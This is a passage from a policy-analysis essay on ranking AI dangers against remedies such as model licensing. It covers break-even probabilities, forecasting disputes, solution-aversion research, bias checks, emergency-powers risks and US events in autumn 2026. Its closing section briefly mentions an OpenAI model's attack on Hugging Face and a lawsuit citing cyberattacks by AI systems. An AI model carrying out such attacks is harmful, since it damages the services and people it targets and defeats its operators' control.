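We can also work backwards to find how likely A must be before licensing is worth its harms. The direct cost of licensing and its effect on B add up to 7 units of harm. Licensing removes a quarter of A, so if p is the probability of A, it prevents 250 × p units of loss. The harm equals the loss prevented when p is 2.8 per cent.

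Resilience prevents 150 × p units and costs 1, so it breaks even at about 0.7 per cent. Licensing overtakes it when

250p − 7 > 150p − 1, or p > 6%

If the probability is between 2.8 and 6 per cent, licensing is better than nothing but worse than resilience. If resilience is already in place, licensing has 15 per cent less of A to prevent, so the probability must be at least about 3.3 per cent for licensing to be worthwhile.

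These thresholds do not show how likely A is. At a probability of 10 per cent, licensing would be worth 18 units and resilience 14, although the side effects of licensing would be the same as at 2 per cent. Deciding whether to adopt licensing therefore requires an estimate of the danger as well as of the harms of licensing.

Doctors face the same choice with risky treatments. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between.

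Testing can be worthwhile for AI as well. The 2 per cent for A may be an average of two possibilities, a four-in-five chance that the true figure is 0.5 per cent and a one-in-five chance that it is 8 per cent. If the government can take only one measure against A and has to act now, it should choose resilience, which is worth 2 units on average. If a study could establish the true figure first, the government would do nothing at 0.5 per cent and adopt licensing, worth 13 units, at 8 per cent. That averages 2.6 units, so the study is worth up to 0.6 units, minus any harm that occurs during the wait.

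### Charging the same harm twice

Until a licensing law is in force, the 6 units of harm that licensing does to B belong in the row for licensing. After that, they belong in B's danger score. An analyst who expects the law might mistakenly count them twice, by starting B at 18 and also entering the 6 units in the row for licensing.

That mistake would move B above A in the problem ranking, even though no government has passed the law. With B at 18, the competition measure appears to be worth 2.6 units, more than resilience.

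Subtracting the 6 units from A causes a similar problem. A falls to 14 but stays above B, so their order does not reveal the error. Because 15 per cent of 14 is only 2.1, the net benefit of resilience falls to 1.1 units, less than that of the competition measure.

An analyst allowing for a law that may pass whatever they recommend should adjust both estimates. If the law has a 20 per cent chance of passing, B's expected loss rises to 13.2. The law would also reduce A, so A's expected loss falls to 19. Adjusting only B would count the law's harm but leave out its benefit.

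### If resilience does nothing

The example so far favors critics of licensing because it includes a good alternative, resilience. If resilience had no benefit, it would score −1 and licensing would still score −2, so the best available response to A would be to do nothing, which scores zero. B would then lead the problem ranking with 1.4, while A would still lead the danger ranking by 20 to 12.

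Research could still reverse the ranking of problems. Suppose a study costing 0.4 units had an even chance of finding a form of licensing that left B at 30 per cent. That form of licensing would be worth 4 units, so the study would be worth 2 on average, or 1.6 after its cost, and A would return to the top. Wiener would call such licensing a risk-superior move.

The failure of resilience also makes licensing easier to justify at higher probabilities, because licensing no longer has to be better than resilience. It is then the best response to A once the probability passes 2.8 per cent. The case against licensing therefore depends partly on how much resilience governments deliver.

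### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise, at least if it used real numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. No such record exists for human extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stand-ins such as the extinction of animal species are no help in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from physics and from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgement,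 which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork.

The guesses vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasting specialists was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another. The experts' figure, used in place of A's 2 per cent, would narrowly justify licensing over doing nothing, while the specialists' figure would not justify even resilience.

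A good track record does not settle whose estimates to believe, because a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of every rare disaster and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one.

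These are serious objections to treating a figure for extinction as a measurement, but they are weaker for danger A, because terrorists have attacked people with pathogens before and researchers can test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who saw the results of such a trial. Most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of estimates became notably narrower. But they had also seen one another's answers, so imitation may explain some of the narrowing.

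Narayanan and Kapoor discuss many reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk of extinction but leave aside reasons why they might understate it, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is fair in a debate about licensing, but a danger ranking has to correct errors in both directions because it does not assume any restrictions.

They also apply their doubts to the remedies, writing in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the effects of policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that nonproliferation might make catastrophe more likely. In the example, if licensing had a 70 per cent chance of cutting A by a quarter and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth, its break-even probability would rise from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent. Their own prediction is also uncertain. A reader commenting on the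 2024 essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk.

Another reader questioned the baseline. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI development without safety work is harder to define, because companies make their systems controllable partly so they can sell them. Estimating AI dangers under present policy avoids this problem.

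### Ranges instead of single figures

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts that a single probability is a poor measure of the risk of AI catastrophe and proposes reporting two figures. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the degree of Belief in a star is one in six. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance.

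Two experts may both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent, though one has strong evidence for that figure and the other has almost no evidence either way. In one study that Lohn cites, a concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as a sceptical group's.

A range is often enough for a decision. If the evidence on A supported a probability of at least 1 per cent and could not rule out 20 per cent, resilience would be worthwhile across the whole range, because it breaks even at 0.7 per cent. Licensing would be worthwhile only at the high end, so the government would need to know more before adopting it. Lohn warns that the probability can fall outside such a range when experts conflict, so a government should treat the comparison as a rough check.

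### Policies that suit any forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor instead look for robust policies. In the 2024 essay, they ask for policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Licensing fails that test in the example because it loses 7 units if A can't happen.

Strictly, resilience also fails, because it loses the 1 unit it costs. It would pass if the same vaccine stocks and disease monitoring also did more than 1 unit of good against natural epidemics, which is plausible. Robust policies tend to have benefits that do not depend on the disputed danger.

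The test covers only the case where the danger is small. A policy should also perform well if the danger is large. One way to examine both cases is to calculate regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If A turns out to be impossible, a government that adopted licensing has a regret of 7. If A's probability turns out to be 10 per cent, a government that chose resilience gets 14 units where licensing would have given 18, a regret of 4. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would therefore choose resilience.

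At a probability of 20 per cent, though, the regret from choosing resilience rises to 14, and licensing becomes the cautious choice. The switch happens at 13 per cent. A government can use this rule without saying how likely A is, but it still has to judge the danger when it decides whether a probability above 13 per cent is believable enough to include.

### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

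Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on moral grounds, because it would restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They write that such restrictions need the most justification when the burden falls unevenly. A ban on open models would require some people and companies to give up something valuable because of a danger they do not believe in. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they felt the government was exceeding its authority.

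A person who might die in an attack could make a similar complaint, since the belief that AI is safe enough to leave unlicensed is also controversial and a reasonable person could reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours inaction because it treats a restriction by the state as worse than a harm the state failed to prevent. Many people share that view, and it can justify a higher threshold. If the loss of freedom counted as 3 more units of harm, the probability needed to justify licensing would rise from 2.8 to 4 per cent.

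Some people may think that licensing breaks a rule and that no probability could justify it. For them, the calculation cannot settle whether to adopt licensing, but they could still put A first in the danger ranking.

### A decision without numbers still implies one

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. A stronger version of the usual reply starts from what governments already do.

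Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reviews the judge Richard Posner's method of finding the probability that a government's spending against a disaster implies, which is to divide the spending by the loss the disaster would cause. Posner counted about $4 million a year spent on the danger from asteroids and put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion. These figures imply an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million, far below the scientific estimate of about 1 in 250,000. Parson was persuaded by the conclusion that governments should spend more.

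Parson also explains where the method fails. It compares total spending with total loss, but what matters is how much the next dollar would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however likely the disaster is. Money is also a poor measure of effort against bioterrorism, where the main proposals include more police powers and limits on research. Parson notes that Posner abandoned the method at that point and argued directly about liberty and security.

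A low budget is therefore weak evidence that officials think a danger is unlikely. The reply is stronger when the choice is about one measure with stated effects. With the example's figures, a government that rejects licensing because its side effects are too large is acting as if A's probability were below 2.8 per cent. If it does not believe the probability is that low, it must think that licensing prevents less than a quarter of A, that the harm to B is worse than 6 units, or that the restriction is wrong at any probability.

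US regulators often have to decide without a full set of numbers. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) describes a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's measurable costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation adopted it anyway, citing benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child. In effect, the department judged those benefits to be worth at least as much as the shortfall.

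Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends making such judgements explicit through break-even analysis. Officials work out how large the unknown benefit would have to be, then look for upper or lower limits on it, or for similar cases with known figures. If they find neither, they should state what information is missing and the conditions under which the rule would be justified. In the example, they would say that the licence is better than doing nothing if the probability of mass-casualty misuse over ten years is above 2.8 per cent, the licence prevents at least a quarter of the expected loss, and it raises the chance of entrenched power by no more than 15 percentage points. People who disagree about whether all three conditions hold could still accept that statement and see which condition new evidence affects.

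## Checking whether dislike of a remedy has lowered the estimate of the danger

Break-even analysis requires people to estimate the probability of the danger, and their feelings about the remedy may already have affected that estimate. Someone who hates licensing might put the chance of mass-casualty misuse at 1 per cent, but would have put it at 2 per cent on the same evidence if they liked the usual remedy. In the worked example, that difference would cut danger A from 20 units to 10, below danger B's 12.

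Disbelieving in a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution is called solution aversion. Most of the research on it concerns climate change.

### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Republicans in the United States doubt climate science much more than Democrats do. One explanation is that they find the effects of warming less frightening. Another, which Campbell and Kay (2014) suggested in *Solution Aversion*, is that the best-known remedies involve taxes and regulation, which conflict with many Republicans' values. They tested this in one correlational study and three experiments.

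In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. One version emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, and the other emphasised the free market, for example through new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 22 per cent of Republicans who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

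Another experiment was about air pollution that damages the lungs. Together, the three environmental studies suggested that Republicans were more sceptical partly because the most widely discussed remedies conflicted with their values.

The last experiment was about violent break-ins by intruders. Participants read proposals for either tighter or looser gun laws, and supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser laws. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives. Troy Campbell told Duke Today that a remedy should not logically affect belief in a problem, but that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

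The climate result could have other explanations. Some participants may have been predicting how much warming would remain after the policy. But then Republicans in the free-market group who expected the technology to work would have predicted less warming, and more of them predicted at least the amount given in the statement. Some people may also have given a low figure to protest the tax, without changing their minds about the climate, and this is harder to rule out.

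The experiments were also small. Each had fewer than 200 participants, according to Duke Today, and only some were Republicans. If 30 Republicans had read each version, for example, chance alone could have produced the 33-point gap from a true gap of anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

### What larger studies leave of the claim

Later research has found much smaller effects from climate messages in general. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants. The average message moved attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is very small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Neither the type of message nor the participants' politics made a statistically significant difference. Too few experiments used economic messages for the analysis to separate messages about free-market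 remedies from messages about the economic damage from warming.

Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, estimates from two reviews that a message changes the mind of one in every 43 people who see it, on average. It thinks messages about free-market policies may be among the better ones for conservatives, though the data are limited.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) ran five replication studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, under a plan the journal had accepted in advance. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between political parties. No message increased donations to environmental causes.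 Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that messages about the scientific consensus were the most effective at raising belief that the world has warmed.

It is unclear how a free-market message did. Campbell and Kay co-wrote the megastudy with researchers who developed other well-known climate messages, so their message may well have been one of the ten. But neither the study's abstract nor Stanford's account of it gives a result for that message.

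The megastudy is still evidence against a large effect. Solution aversion predicts that a message about a remedy will affect the two parties differently, and Voelkel and colleagues found little such difference. But the megastudy tests less directly whether disliking a remedy lowers belief in the problem, because it measured whether each message persuaded people at all, while Campbell and Kay compared two remedies with each other. A free-market message might persuade hardly anyone even if a message about carbon taxes put some people off.

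A larger experiment on a similar idea, reported in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), supports the direction of the original result. It included 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some of them learned that scientists were considering geoengineering (large technical projects to counteract warming) as a supplement to cutting emissions. Among them, people with opposing cultural values disagreed less about the evidence for climate change.

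Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the text participants read did not reflect scientific opinion about geoengineering. That would matter to a campaigner who wanted to use the text, but a misleading description of a remedy can still show that remedies affect belief. A more serious problem is that later experiments using geoengineering as the remedy have produced conflicting results. Less disagreement is also not always an improvement, since two groups can converge when the worried one becomes less worried.

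Together, these studies suggest that solution aversion probably exists, but that its effect is much smaller than a jump from 22 to 55 per cent. An analyst should check for it as a possible error but not assume that it explains most of anyone's doubt.

### Nobody seems to have run the experiment for AI

No published experiment appears to have varied the remedy for an AI danger and then measured how likely people thought the danger was, though several studies come close.

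In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between types of regulation that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or industry did the regulating, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers grouped respondents by perceived risk and did not measure whether the options changed that perception. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, but their views on who should regulate, and at what level, differed less from other people's.

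This is a hint that solution aversion is not a major influence on public opinion about AI. If dislike of government rules made people play down the risk, those who saw little risk should have leaned clearly towards self-regulation. The hint is weak because the question about risk was general, and people who write about catastrophic AI have much stronger views on licensing than the average respondent.

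*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The messages varied the danger and not the remedy, so the poor result for existential risk cannot show that people disliked a remedy.

Surveys find that people who are more worried about AI also tend to want stricter regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current rules were not strict enough had a 59.8 per cent chance of being strongly concerned about uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7 per cent for people who thought the rules were appropriate. Fear of AI may lead people to want stricter rules, or people who like strict rules may be readier to believe that AI is dangerous. Someone might also hold both views only because they distrust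 technology companies.

Researchers usually assume that perceived risk affects support for a remedy, rather than the reverse. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used perceived risk among 1,099 surveyed Americans to predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. A survey taken at one time cannot confirm that assumption. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) acknowledged the same difficulty in studying climate change. Belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or an emissions trading scheme, especially among Republicans and independents, but opposition to the policies might have reduced the belief.

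The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would give everyone the same evidence about AI and pathogens, then randomly assign each person to read about a licensing law, public spending on vaccines, or nothing further. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an attack under present policy. The researchers would need to recruit enough people who dislike licensing, and enough who favour it, to see whether reading about it shifts the two groups' estimates in opposite directions.

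### People who want the remedy

A person can also overestimate a danger because they welcome its remedy. Someone who has wanted to restrain large technology companies for years may find it easy to believe in a catastrophe that calls for regulation. Suppose that person puts danger A at 4 per cent when an unbiased reading of the evidence would give 2. Licensing then appears to gain 3 units when it would actually lose 2.

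Companies may have financial reasons to exaggerate the dangers of AI, especially if they expect to influence the rules and their smaller competitors would struggle to comply. But a company can also gain by understating a danger, because admitting that its models are hazardous may lead to delays, lawsuits and nervous customers. The same company might therefore exaggerate the danger of open models and play down the danger of its own. An analyst has to ask what the company would gain from each claim, not just whether it benefits from fear of AI.

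Trust in government may also affect belief. In the mathematical model of *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024), people's belief in climate change depends on how far they trust their government, but only because they have motives to believe one thing or another. By the same logic, a person who expects officials to abuse licensing has a stronger motive to doubt the danger that would justify it than a person who trusts them.

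Distrust of the government can also be a sound reason to doubt evidence it supplies. The tests for whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" are classified, so the public has to take officials' word for the result. Someone who thinks those officials want more power may reasonably give it less weight. Such distrust does not justify ignoring evidence from other sources, such as a published trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

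### What proof of bias can show

Accusations of bias are common in arguments about AI because they are easy to make and hard to answer. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that motivated reasoning and a general foreboding about the future may influence experts who fear extinction. It offers this to explain why so many intelligent people hold "an unreasonable position". But the essay needs other arguments to show that the position is unreasonable, since there may be nothing to explain if it is reasonable. Critics of licensing face a similar accusation when their opponents dismiss them as libertarians who cannot admit that a problem needs government.

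Bias makes a person's word less reliable as evidence, but it doesn't make their belief false. Suppose you think a danger is equally likely to be small or large, and a critic tells you it is small. An unbiased critic might say so 90 per cent of the time when the danger is small and 30 per cent of the time when it is large, so hearing it from such a critic should raise your confidence that the danger is small from 50 to 75 per cent. If you then learn that the critic hates the remedy so much that they would say "small" 90 per cent of the time in either case, your confidence should return to 50 per cent but not fall below it, because the critic's bias is no evidence that the danger is large.

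This applies only to the critic's opinion. Any reasons the critic gives that you can check, such as existing defences against an attack, are as good as they would be from anyone else.

Beliefs that go against a person's preferences deserve some extra weight. Toner opposes strict limits on access to AI but still thinks the worry about catastrophic misuse is basically right. Hendrycks and colleagues take the same danger very seriously, though they prefer not to license models. These positions show that people can reject a remedy without dismissing the danger it addresses, although they don't prove that the danger is large.

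People also choose their work partly because of what they believe. Those who think AI is dangerous are more likely to join a safety organisation and less likely to found an AI company. Founders and safety staff would therefore give different estimates of the danger even if nobody in either group were biased.

### Checks on an estimate

One check is to write down the probability of the danger before naming any remedy, along with the period, the policy assumed, the size of the loss and the main evidence. An analyst can revise the figure later but should note what new evidence prompted the change. If the only thing that happened between the two estimates was a meeting about licensing, the revision is suspect. This check is weaker for experienced analysts, who already know which remedies are proposed for which dangers. They may benefit from estimating the parts first, such as the chance that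 a novice could complete a particular laboratory procedure, because it is less obvious which policy each answer would support.

One check is to imagine a different remedy and estimate the danger again. A person who dislikes licensing can imagine that the only effective response to AI-assisted bioterrorism is a prize for inventing better vaccines. A person who favours regulation can imagine that the only effective response is one they would hate, such as exempting AI companies from lawsuits. The estimate should stay the same, since it assumes present policy in every case.

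People who know the purpose of this exercise can repeat their first answer. A group can avoid that by giving all its members the same evidence, with a remedy chosen at random for each, and comparing their estimates of the danger. The organisers should say that the remedies are only illustrations, because a harsh proposal might otherwise suggest that somebody in government knows the danger is serious. With a dozen analysts, a difference on one danger could easily be chance, so a pattern across many dangers is stronger evidence.

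If the estimates change, the test does not show which figure is right, so the analyst can rank the risks with each. A's expected loss is 10 units at 1 per cent and 20 units at 2 per cent. A ranks above B only at the higher figure, which is a reason to look for more evidence about A. If both figures had put A above B, the bias would not have affected the order.

**Different people should estimate the danger and the harms of the remedy.** Someone who has spent a month studying how licensing boards abuse their power is poorly placed to judge the chance of a pandemic impartially. But separate teams are not enough, as the Red Book committee found when it looked at separate offices. If campaigners for licensing estimate the danger and campaigners against it estimate the harms of licensing, both estimates may be too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Each team should include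 people who like the remedy and people who don't. The danger team should record its estimate of the danger under present policy before it sees the proposed measures.

**Listing a remedy's consequences before scoring it** is a check for people who like the remedy too much. In an experiment reported in *Side effects may include*, people rated policies lower after listing the policies' consequences, in all seven areas tested. The size of the drop showed no sign of being linked to education or a reflective style of thinking, so an expert panel should make the list as well. The drop seemed larger for solutions people had thought of themselves, though this was tested in only one area, theft of office supplies. The person who proposed a licensing scheme should therefore not be the only one to list what could go wrong with it.

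## Publishing a ranking that governments may act on

An analyst whose estimate has passed these checks may still hesitate to publish it. Officials, journalists and campaigners read rankings such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, and some may treat the top-ranked risk as a reason for drastic action. A frightened government that claims emergency powers may misuse them and refuse to give them up. An analyst who expects this has a reason not to rank catastrophe first. Acting on that reason would mean knowingly publishing a figure the analyst doesn't believe, whereas solution aversion can affect people without their noticing.

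Publishing a ranking is an action, so an analyst can score it with the formula for actions. In the worked example, suppose that emergency powers would raise the chance of entrenched power from 30 to 80 per cent, which is 20 units of harm, and do nothing about danger A. If naming A as the largest danger makes such powers 2 percentage points more likely, the expected harm is 0.4 units. If it also makes the government 10 percentage points more likely to fund resilience, which would reduce harm by 2 units, the expected gain is 0.2 units. On these invented figures, publishing does more harm than good. That is a reason to think hard about how, or whether, to publish, but it doesn't change the estimate of 20 units for danger A.

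### Thiel's world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, gave a bold version of the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he warned of government overreach and a one-world state. The lectures were about the Antichrist, the biblical enemy whose rise begins the end times, but his political argument does not depend on the theology. He argued that constantly hearing about AI, nuclear war and climate change makes people afraid, and that a leader who offers them "peace and safety" through global control ends up ruling a world state.

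Thiel told The New York Times that "one-world governance" is the default political answer to existential risks, in an interview that Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He called his account of how the Antichrist might take over a "speculative thesis", according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025). WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* sums up his view as a ranking in which the elite that promises protection from AI is more dangerous than AI.

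To support that ranking, Thiel would need to compare how likely the two dangers are, as Caplan tried to do for his totalitarian world government. Thiel's warning sign is also a poor one, because a scientist who has found a real threat may talk about existential risk as often as a politician who wants power.

Critics have mostly attacked Thiel's motives. He restated the argument in the magazine First Things, and Fortune (2026) objected that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* finds that Thiel himself fits his description of a figure obsessed with control and surveillance. New Humanist grants that his investments in AI make his warning easy to dismiss, but takes the question seriously because frightened democracies have suspended freedoms before. That history is better evidence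 than Thiel's word, and people who take extinction seriously have used it to make a similar case.

### How a danger leaves ordinary politics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call the study of global catastrophes vital but argue that it could make catastrophe more likely. They reason that greater fear makes it easier for a government to justify emergency powers, and that no fear is greater than that of human extinction.

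Fear can lead to emergency powers through securitisation, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If enough people agree, officials can take the issue out of ordinary politics and treat it as a matter of national security. Unelected military and intelligence officials then make more of the decisions. The Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars, explained that a threat to survival makes exceptional measures seem legitimate (Hobson, 2023, *Existential security*).

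The classified tests in the June 2026 executive order moved part of US AI policy in this direction, but the scheme was voluntary and created no emergency power.

Cremer and Kemp give several precedents. The United States adopted the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. Nuclear weapons led the country to let the president alone order a launch, and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation may not be causal, because a badly run government might both lose more lives and use more emergency powers.

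In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the United States may be especially prone to this because so many people can block an ordinary law. Presidents are therefore tempted to act alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act. Acting alone can also be morally satisfying, because most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

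The PATRIOT Act followed an attack and nuclear secrecy followed a new weapon, rather than a published estimate. These precedents are good evidence that fear can produce lasting government powers, but weaker evidence that a ranking can. They also give a reason to publish, because a ranking that leads hospitals to prepare could help prevent an attack that would prompt a crackdown.

Cremer and Kemp ask scholars to be truthful about uncertainty, to consider the worst that their own proposals could do, and to submit those proposals to democratic oversight. They do not ask scholars to play down the danger. They also want risk assessments to include the dangers of responding to a risk, as the UN climate panel's assessments do. A ranking of dangers could do this by listing the abuse of emergency powers separately.

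Unlike most critics of licensing, they are open to banning a dangerous technology outright. They object more to a proposal Nick Bostrom considered, which was to track everyone with wearable cameras and microphones in case a future invention made mass destruction easy. A ban that legislators debate in public may give officials less power than permanent surveillance would, so fear of emergency powers is not always a reason to choose the remedy that restricts developers least.

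### What followed the warnings of September 2026

In early September, OpenAI published several posts expressing worry. In one, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was not prepared for AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

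Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the Anthropic researcher's warning differed because key staff still at the company endorsed it. Chief executives of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Few published rankings will get as much attention, so if alarm about AI readily led to emergency powers, this was a likely time for it to happen.

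For about a week, Congress seemed ready to act. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, amid what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called a panic.

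The effort soon faltered. By 16 September, Congress had almost no time left to pass a law before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Senator John Kennedy tried and failed to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Any one senator can refuse such a request, so the failure shows little about how many supported the bill. A Republican objection also stopped a safety bill backed by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

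That same day, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), moving away from the kind of international agreement that some people were demanding and Thiel fears.

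The strongest demand came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity. A halt would be a severe remedy, but the groups are seeking it through the courts rather than by emergency decree.

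Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but they did not seem alarmed, and on 19 November the company raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

None of this gave the government emergency powers over AI, so the response was not too strong in the way the argument predicts. The government had acted abruptly in June, when its export order led Anthropic to shut down two models, but that was before the warnings.

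Whether the response was too weak depends on how large the danger is. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure will find voluntary audits badly inadequate, but the same audits may seem ample to a person who puts the chance at one in a million. Judging the response therefore requires an honest estimate of the danger, and a shaded ranking would not provide one.

It is also hard to tell how much of the response the warnings caused. Hawley, for example, opened an investigation into the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July. Basu presents the accord as a response to a run of safety failures. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years with far less effect, which suggests that the recent incidents and Anthropic's new prominence explain much of the attention. The lawsuit is most clearly linked to the companies' statements, because the complaint uses them as evidence.

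The episode is reassuring about Thiel's world state, but it covers only three months under a president who prefers companies to police themselves. Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, have since won back control of Congress. In the example, publishing does net harm if it raises the chance of emergency powers by more than 1 percentage point. One autumn without emergency powers is too little evidence to rule out an increase that small.

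### Who loses from a shaded ranking

Suppose the analyst publishes A as 10 units instead of 20, which puts it below B's 12. Resilience then appears to be worth 0.5 units, less than the competition measure's 1.4, when it is really worth 2. A government with money for one measure would choose competition and lose 0.6 units by doing so. A careful government would have rejected licensing even without the shading, because licensing does net harm at either figure.

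The analyst may worry about a careless government, but other people read the ranking too. A vaccine maker, a hospital and a charity have no emergency powers to abuse, and each might have responded to the true figure with a mild and useful measure. As Jeffrey argued about scientific hypotheses, one estimate can matter to many decisions.

Readers who discover the shading may stop trusting the analyst. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their words in the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The claim may be unfair to some of them, but anyone who believes it will trust their reassurances less. Newton thinks suspicion of AI companies' motives helps explain why the public dismissed existential risk for so long.

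The damage may extend to people who did nothing wrong. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines how physicists judged whether their experiments might cause a disaster. It argues that flawed discussions of risk reduce the credibility of all scientists and eventually make public debate less rational. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and it concerns poor reasoning more than deceit, but readers would probably forgive deceit less easily.

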